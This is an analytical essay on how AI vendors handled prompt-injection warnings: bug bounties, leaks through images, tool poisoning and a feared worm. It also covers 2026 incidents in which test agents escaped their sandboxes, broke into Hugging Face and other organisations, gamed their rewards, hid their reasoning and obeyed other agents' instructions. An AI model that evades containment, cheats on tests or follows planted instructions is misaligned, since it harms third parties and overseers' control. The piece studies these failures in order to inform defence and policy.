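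These cases are not a random sample. Rehberger reported at least seven of them, and researchers have more reason to publish when a vendor ignores them, which makes vendors look worse. Vendors can also control what becomes public. According to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, Rehberger reported a way to steal email in early 2024 and waited for Microsoft's consent before publishing it. Google learned in July 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test and, as Willison noted, disclosed this only when the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Those break-ins did not involve injection, but a company could keep an injection quiet in the same way. Outsiders can't count the flaws that vendors found and fixed privately. The table therefore can't show how often vendors respond well, though a single counterexample can show that an explanation is incomplete.

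### Six possible explanations

Vendors acted readily when the fix disrupted users little. Anthropic made people click before Claude showed an image, which few would mind. But disruption can't explain the handling of the faked clicks in Claude's extension, for which the finder had proposed a one-line fix. It better explains why GitHub and Microsoft made their general controls optional. GitHub's Lockdown mode hides genuine bug reports as well as planted ones, and Microsoft's Copilot is less useful to anyone who deals with customers if it ignores outside email.

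Warnings were also more likely to be acted on when one company controlled the faulty part. Zapier could repair its own plugin, whereas nobody had sole responsibility for fixing MCP tool poisoning. But OpenAI controlled the whole ChatGPT interface and took eight months to begin blocking the leak of data through images.

Security teams already have a procedure for flaws that fit an existing category. Copilot could switch off its own approvals, which was a familiar kind of permission error, and Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number and fixed it in about six weeks. EchoLeak also received a CVE number, with a critical score, but the fix took four or five months.

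Public demonstrations sometimes produced immediate results. Cline ignored Khan for weeks, then removed its automated system within 30 minutes of his publication. But Rehberger demonstrated ChatGPT's image leak in public for months before OpenAI acted.

Microsoft closed the image leak in Bing Chat, a consumer product, in about two months, but took longer to fix EchoLeak, which exposed companies' private files. That doesn't fit the idea that vendors protect business customers first, although Google's quick acceptance of the Vertex AI report does.

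Competition is the hardest explanation to test, because companies rarely admit that a rival hurried them. Google launched Antigravity with known flaws when Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot were already established. But Anthropic limited Claude for Chrome to a small pilot even though Perplexity's Comet was already available.

The first two explanations work best together. Vendors were most likely to fix a flaw properly when one company could do it in ordinary software and users would hardly notice. Publicity mostly affected when they fixed it. When a full repair needed a better model, researchers had less advice to give. Willison told the analyst firm RedMonk in late 2023 that he could normally tell a developer how to close a security hole, but had nothing to recommend for prompt injection.

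### What vendors counted as a bug

Microsoft's Andrew Paverd said in The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast 7.17.24* (2024) that a bounty programme first needs "a really clear definition of what we mean by bugs". Prompt injection was hard to define as a bug because the same technique can produce a silly poem or steal someone's email.

OpenAI (2023) launched its bug bounty programme on 11 April 2023, two days after Rehberger reported the image leak, with rewards of $200 to $20,000. The rules excluded jailbreaks and made-up answers on the grounds that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". They also excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses unless these had a further security impact that OpenAI could verify directly (quoted at length in BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security*).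 The image leak seems to meet that exception, since it sent private conversations to a stranger's server and OpenAI could fix it without changing the model. The wording of the rules therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI declined to act.

Microsoft's first severity rules for AI came out that August. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) excluded injections that affected only the attacker and rated those that reached other users as more severe. On 12 October, Microsoft opened a bounty programme for its consumer chatbot. The same month, Google (2023) accepted reports of injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or property, as well as injections into tools whose output helped to make decisions about users. Google did not accept reports of jailbreaks in a person's own session.

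Both companies had brought the most serious injections into scope within about eight months of Greshake and colleagues' first paper. OpenAI did not name these attacks until March 2026, when it opened a second programme for safety problems. That programme accepts reports of planted text that makes a victim's agent leak private information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026).

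That threshold keeps reviewers from spending time on flukes, but it also excludes attacks that would worry a victim. An attack that works one time in five does not qualify, although an attacker can repeat it until it works. Reviewers still need some protection from bad reports. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Google stopped accepting reports about flaws in its open-source products in October 2026 because invalid, AI-written submissions had overwhelmed its staff.

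In its 2025 bounty programme for AI flaws, Google probably judged a prompt injection by its result, treating one that only changed what a model wrote as a content problem and one that caused a harmful action as a security flaw. This would explain why SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* described prompt injection as out of scope, while OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gave an injection that unlocks someone's front door as an example of a qualifying bug. The programme paid up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a leading product, and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data.

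Microsoft now makes the same distinction in its severity table. It rates an injection that steals another user's data, or acts with that user's privileges, as critical if the victim does not have to click anything and as important if they do. The entry cites Greshake and Rehberger, so their work at least shaped how Microsoft classifies later reports.

The classification also affects the reward. Microsoft's Copilot Bounty Program pays up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, $12,000 for information disclosure and $30,000 for code injection. A report that fits several categories earns the highest award, so researchers have good reason to show what an injection can do, not just that it works.

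Some exclusions weaken the incentive to report the hardest problems. Google does not pay for issues it already knows about. Anthropic gave the same reason for not paying Ayush Paul, who reported a letter-by-letter leak from Claude. Microsoft may also refuse to pay for types of flaw where it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". These rules stop a company from paying repeatedly for one discovery, but under them a flaw can stay open for years while further reports of it earn nothing.

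Microsoft's bug bounties covered its business assistant less than its consumer one. Adam Logue reported a data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it within six weeks but paid nothing because the product was out of scope, according to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. A later bounty for the product ran for one month in early 2026 and was open only to participants in one hacking event. It excluded flaws that Microsoft addressed only by updating its documentation, such as by adding a caution to users.

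The Logue case shows that a vendor can fix a flaw promptly without a bounty. Larger rewards may still attract more skilled researchers. OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 in November 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any. Each time a shuttle came back safely, that amount of damage seemed more acceptable, and it became part of the standard for judging the next flight.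 On Vaughan's account, nobody had to break the rules or knowingly gamble with lives, because the standard had shifted.

Rehberger applied the idea of normalization of deviance to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) recommended that December in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Companies let a model take important actions even though it may not follow its instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they gradually drop their precautions. Rehberger wrote that they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

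The idea describes some users of coding agents well. Many Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks turned off. Willison admitted that he too gave coding agents almost complete control of his computer and felt reassured each time they didn't wipe it.

In one respect, the agents' users have less information than NASA did. Every shuttle flight stressed the O-rings, and engineers could inspect the damage. A coding session in which nobody attacks the agent doesn't test its resistance to attack, so thousands of uneventful sessions are very weak evidence of security.

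But a company that relaxes a precaution isn't necessarily normalising deviance. Anthropic made auto mode the default after a study in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did. That is a better reason than a run of good luck, even though Rehberger beat auto mode within two weeks. Willison later agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed instructions from the website. The attack therefore supports Willison's 2022 forecast about defences against injection less than it first seemed to, but it still shows that auto mode can fail.

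### Willison's forecast of a disaster

In January 2026, Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" in coding agent security within a year (*LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*). In the worst version, planted text would take over a programmer's computer and add itself to the software packages the programmer could publish, spreading to other people's computers. He conceded that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing injection attack, and that none had happened. A forecast that someone keeps renewing will probably come true eventually, so the one-year deadline matters in judging this one.

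In May 2026 Willison wrote that the disaster was one "that we still haven't seen". On 8 August he repeated the forecast and said he would dearly like it to be wrong by the end of the year. Several incidents in 2026 resembled parts of it:

- **Cline** came closest in method, but the altered package did little damage.
- **Bankrbot**, an agent connected to a cryptocurrency wallet, obeyed a disguised instruction that the chatbot Grok had decoded for it. Giskard (2026) put the loss at $150,000 to $174,000 and reported that about 80 per cent of the money came back. This is a clearer theft by injection than anything at Cline, though a small one, and it did not involve a coding agent.
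- **Instagram** accounts belonging to well-known people fell to hackers who simply asked Meta's support chatbot to link a new email address. Willison thought this hardly counted as prompt injection, since the chatbot should never have had the power to hand over an account.
- **Hugging Face** suffered a five-day attack in July by an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment. This made headlines, but no outsider had hijacked the agent.

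None of these is the disaster that Willison described, and his deadline is the end of December. The worm he feared looks more plausible than it did in January. In October the cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quoted, pointed out that OpenAI's agents had left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and that these had changed what other agents did. He argued that if personal agents passed on messages in the same way through email or shared documents, an attacker would have what they needed to make a worm.

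### The vendors' case for releasing anyway

The companies can reasonably say that they did not hide the risk, since OpenAI and Anthropic published warnings and some unflattering test results alongside their agents. The tools were also useful, even to their critics. Willison was deeply sceptical of browser agents, but in December 2025 he used Claude in Chrome to find a website setting he had forgotten how to change. The task took under two minutes, and he watched the agent "like a hawk". Recorded harm was also small. In late 2023 he knew of nobody who had lost money to a prompt injection, and the Bankrbot loss two and a half years later was minor by the standards of cybercrime.

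The companies also argue that they can't learn everything before release. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 bounty rules that it could not predict every way people would use or misuse its technology. Later models are harder to attack. In a public challenge in 2026, about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody extracted its secret. Willison was impressed, but still advised against using such an assistant where an attack could do irreversible damage.

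Each part of this defence has a weakness. A warning reaches the person who installs an agent, but an attack may also expose colleagues and customers whose messages are in that person's inbox and who never agreed to the risk. Low recorded harm is also poor evidence that a new product is safe when few people have connected it to anything valuable.

The strongest argument for releasing a product despite warnings is that the company learns from its use, but this doesn't justify repeating a known mistake. In 2025, vendors were still releasing products that leaked data through images, two years after Microsoft and Anthropic had shown how to stop it. A company also doesn't need millions of users to learn from a release. Anthropic's small pilot of Claude for Chrome let it observe real use while limiting how many people an undiscovered flaw could hurt.

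## What the record implies for warnings about more capable systems

Some researchers now warn that more capable AI could escape human control or help to kill large numbers of people. The history of prompt injection can't show whether they are right. It does show how companies treated earlier warnings that proved technically correct, and it supports an argument that they may act too late on the graver ones:

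1. Developers released tool-using models with a flaw that they themselves called unsolved.
2. They acted fastest when someone could demonstrate the harm safely and the fix was cheap.
3. Some warnings about more capable systems concern harms that nobody can demonstrate safely, and the remedies are expensive.
4. Developers may therefore act on those warnings late.

### How well each step holds up

Developers released products with an unsolved flaw, as OpenAI's security chief acknowledged the day after Atlas launched. But they also tried to limit the risk. For example, OpenAI restricted Atlas's agent, and Anthropic ran a small pilot of Claude for Chrome.

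The evidence for the second step is mixed. In 2025 testers at CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, privately showed OpenAI an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). But OpenAI was slow to block ChatGPT's image leak, which was also easy to demonstrate and fairly easy to fix. Such exceptions weaken the rule, but they don't make the companies look better, because the companies delayed even when acting was easy.

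A current example of the third step is the set of debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believe that the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources who spoke to Axios (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully". Rehberger could steal his own email to prove that ChatGPT leaked it, but nobody can safely stage a real loss of control. The remedies under discussion are to keep future models inside the companies or to stop training new ones, and either would be a far greater sacrifice than blocking images.

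Employees also told Axios they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". The employees are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their claims, but the employees know about models that outsiders have never used. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who said that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

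Researchers can demonstrate part of such a danger in a simulation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, then tested it with another language model simulating every tool. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated companies and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The company's public models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment is useful evidence about what can cause such behaviour, but a sceptic can still say that a model trained to cheat proves little about one that developers tried to train well.

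Companies have also taken expensive precautions before anyone was hurt, which counts against the fourth step. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of training on a leading model after noticing that it was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the exercises. Anthropic also had a commercial reason, since a model that cheats in training is likely to be a worse product, but these cases still show that companies don't always act late, even if they tend to.

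### Agents that left their test environments

The argument faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, using fewer safeguards than its products have. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into parts of its research systems and into Hugging Face.

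No person directed the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were mostly trying to cheat on their tests. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks they discussed with one another came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The break-in did not improve their scores.

In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. The agents caused an outage in early July, but the people leading the response did not realise how significant the earlier signs were. They closed the known routes and resumed testing, and the agents got back on the internet the same day. On the response scale, this was a patch for the reported route, and it failed much as such patches had failed against prompt injection. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these tests. The company later found that its current monitors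 would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, with the earliest cases in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the models used an internet connection that Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, had left open through a misunderstanding, and had not forced their way online. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access. One older model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest model stopped when it reached that conclusion.

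Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. Its spokesperson, quoted by Willison, blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular told Reuters this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, according to The News. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its own tests, most by Claude Mythos 5 (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)).

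In 2021, OpenAI warned that the risks of WebGPT's web access would grow with capability and said it was "working on establishing internal safeguards against them" (OpenAI). It did build safeguards, and by 2026 it monitored many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work, but not every test of a model's ability to attack computers.

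Anthropic left a similar gap. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it later admitted that the effort had not covered evaluations, especially those run by contractors. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. A month later it also blamed two faults in the models, a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier safety reports, so it already had its own warning about them.

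Katie Moussouris, whose company helps others manage software flaws, told Fortune it was striking that the developers had not anticipated the incidents better (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It now monitors all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run these models. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also wrote clearer rules about who must be told of a problem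 and who can stop a run.

Anthropic paused its cyberattack tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training exercises. It built a monitor that blocks escape attempts before the tool call runs. Outside testers must now check that the test environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look outside the environment. They must also tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", so that the instruction still applies if the model finds a connection.

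Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts. The statement Fortune quoted listed no changes. Irregular said it was writing guidance on how to run such tests safely.

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted these remedies within weeks, although the remedies cost far more than most fixes for prompt injection, so expense alone doesn't explain delay. Both companies acted quickly once their models had harmed other organisations, as Cline did once its flaw was public. Researchers warning about a catastrophe have to persuade a company before any such harm has happened.

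### Objections to the comparison

Prompt injection usually involves an attacker who adapts. A model that misbehaves on its own may have no attacker behind it, and its developer can study its reasoning, retrain it and test it again. This technical difference is real, and retraining may already have helped, since GPT-6 Astra never attempted the break-ins that GPT-5.6 Sol often tried in OpenAI's later test. But the argument is about how companies respond to warnings, and the same companies decide how to respond in both cases.

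The two problems also overlapped in July, when one OpenAI agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but did so after another agent posted a message telling it to. A hijacked assistant follows planted text in much the same way. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argues that the Hugging Face agents had not gone rogue. In his view, a language model extends a story that its instructions have begun, and it cannot reassess whether the plan still makes sense. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack, which counts against this account, though Archer could answer that refusing was another way to continue the story. His explanation wouldn't make the agents any less dangerous, because a model that cannot reassess a bad plan needs someone else to stop it.

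The companies may have judged the risk of prompt injection correctly, since recorded losses have been small. But if losses stayed low because thieves had easier methods, that gives no protection against a model that breaks into a company while trying to pass a test.

The companies can also say that fixing problems after they appeared has worked. They closed many of the leaks, their newer models resist most planted text, and they tightened their testing soon after July. But this approach works only when the harm can be undone. A company can replace stolen passwords and rebuild its servers, but it cannot bring back people killed by an engineered disease, or easily regain control of a system that can stop it from doing so. None of this shows that irreversible harm is likely, but a good record of repairing small harms is very weak evidence that companies would avoid it.

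Correcting failures also depends on noticing them. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incidents, and the two victims it had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. Axios' sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it, which would make later failures harder to find.

### Conditions that companies set for themselves

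A company can decide in advance which test results would make it stop. OpenAI did this in its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI slowed the model's release (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI acted on a measurement before the model had hurt anyone, though the attack had surely made the company more cautious.

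Less than four weeks later, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its strongest cyberattack abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued that the length of a pause matters less than whether a company takes "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). OpenAI both set the standard and decided whether it had been met, so outsiders largely have to trust the company's judgment.

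A company can also rewrite its own conditions. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026. Competition makes such promises hard to keep. When the Defense Department cut its use of Claude that winter in a dispute over Anthropic's limits, OpenAI announced within hours a deal to supply models for classified networks (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026)). Anthropic now says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together, which would remove some of this pressure.

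Conditions on release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. This is also a problem for the proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Reporting incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases, and Anthropic found all three Claude incidents within two days of starting. They had gone unnoticed since April, so an earlier report from any company might have exposed them sooner.

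But this reporting was voluntary. Meta confirmed its incident on the day The Information reported it, and Google disclosed its own only after a newspaper asked. Forlini (2026) pointed out that even OpenAI's long report left some matters undisclosed. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations, without waiting for "a more consequential incident".

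A legal duty to report incidents would need a sensible threshold. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents (Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). A regulator that received a report of every one could easily miss the few that mattered, much as invalid reports overwhelmed Google's bug bounty staff. OpenAI's experience in May suggests that near misses should count, because the early signs had harmed nobody outside the company.

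### What governments can require

The European Commission already has powers that could give developers a financial reason to heed warnings. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. These powers may not cover models still being tested. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such testing from the Act. The Commission may soon have to settle the question, because it planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a Bloomberg report on 4 December.

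In June, US President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary evaluations of frontier models (Transformer, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). That month, investors and executives complained about ad hoc government decisions over who could use the models and asked for clear rules (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). A White House body has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

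Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and how much they require:

| Bill | Who tests | Distinctive feature |
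|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Tests come before internal use as well as release |

The SAFE AI Act fits the events of July best. Its tests would cover models that a company keeps for itself, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. Liability would give a company a financial reason to act on a warning before harm occurs. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which none of the other bills would do.

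Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, though emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. Eighteen months before the bill appeared, Radware was just reporting ShadowLeak and Atlas did not exist. The bills may also change substantially or fail. The original FRONTIER Act would have set national standards for independent audits and reporting serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

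When a system relies on tests, developers can also tailor their models to pass them. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned Axios that companies could "game" the benchmarks. The prompt injection defences that passed fixed tests and then failed against adaptive attackers support his point. Evaluators would need to keep writing new tests and try to break a model's safeguards themselves.

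### Preparing for warnings that fail

Another approach assumes that developers will sometimes ignore a good warning, or that someone else will build the dangerous system anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They regard alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, as only one of many defences. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack or accident, the most neglected defence. They accept that slowing AI can provide more time but think some of the industry's critics rely on it too heavily.

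Outside defences did help in the summer's incidents. Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm led the company to investigate. During one of Anthropic's tests, Claude put harmful software on a public site. The site's security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

This approach resembles the advice to limit what a hijacked assistant can do, since both are designed for cases where the model fails. It would be useful even if the warnings about loss of control turned out to be wrong, because criminals will have capable models too. But it works best against harm that victims can detect and survive. The organisations that Claude broke into needed better security and also needed Anthropic to tell them what had happened.
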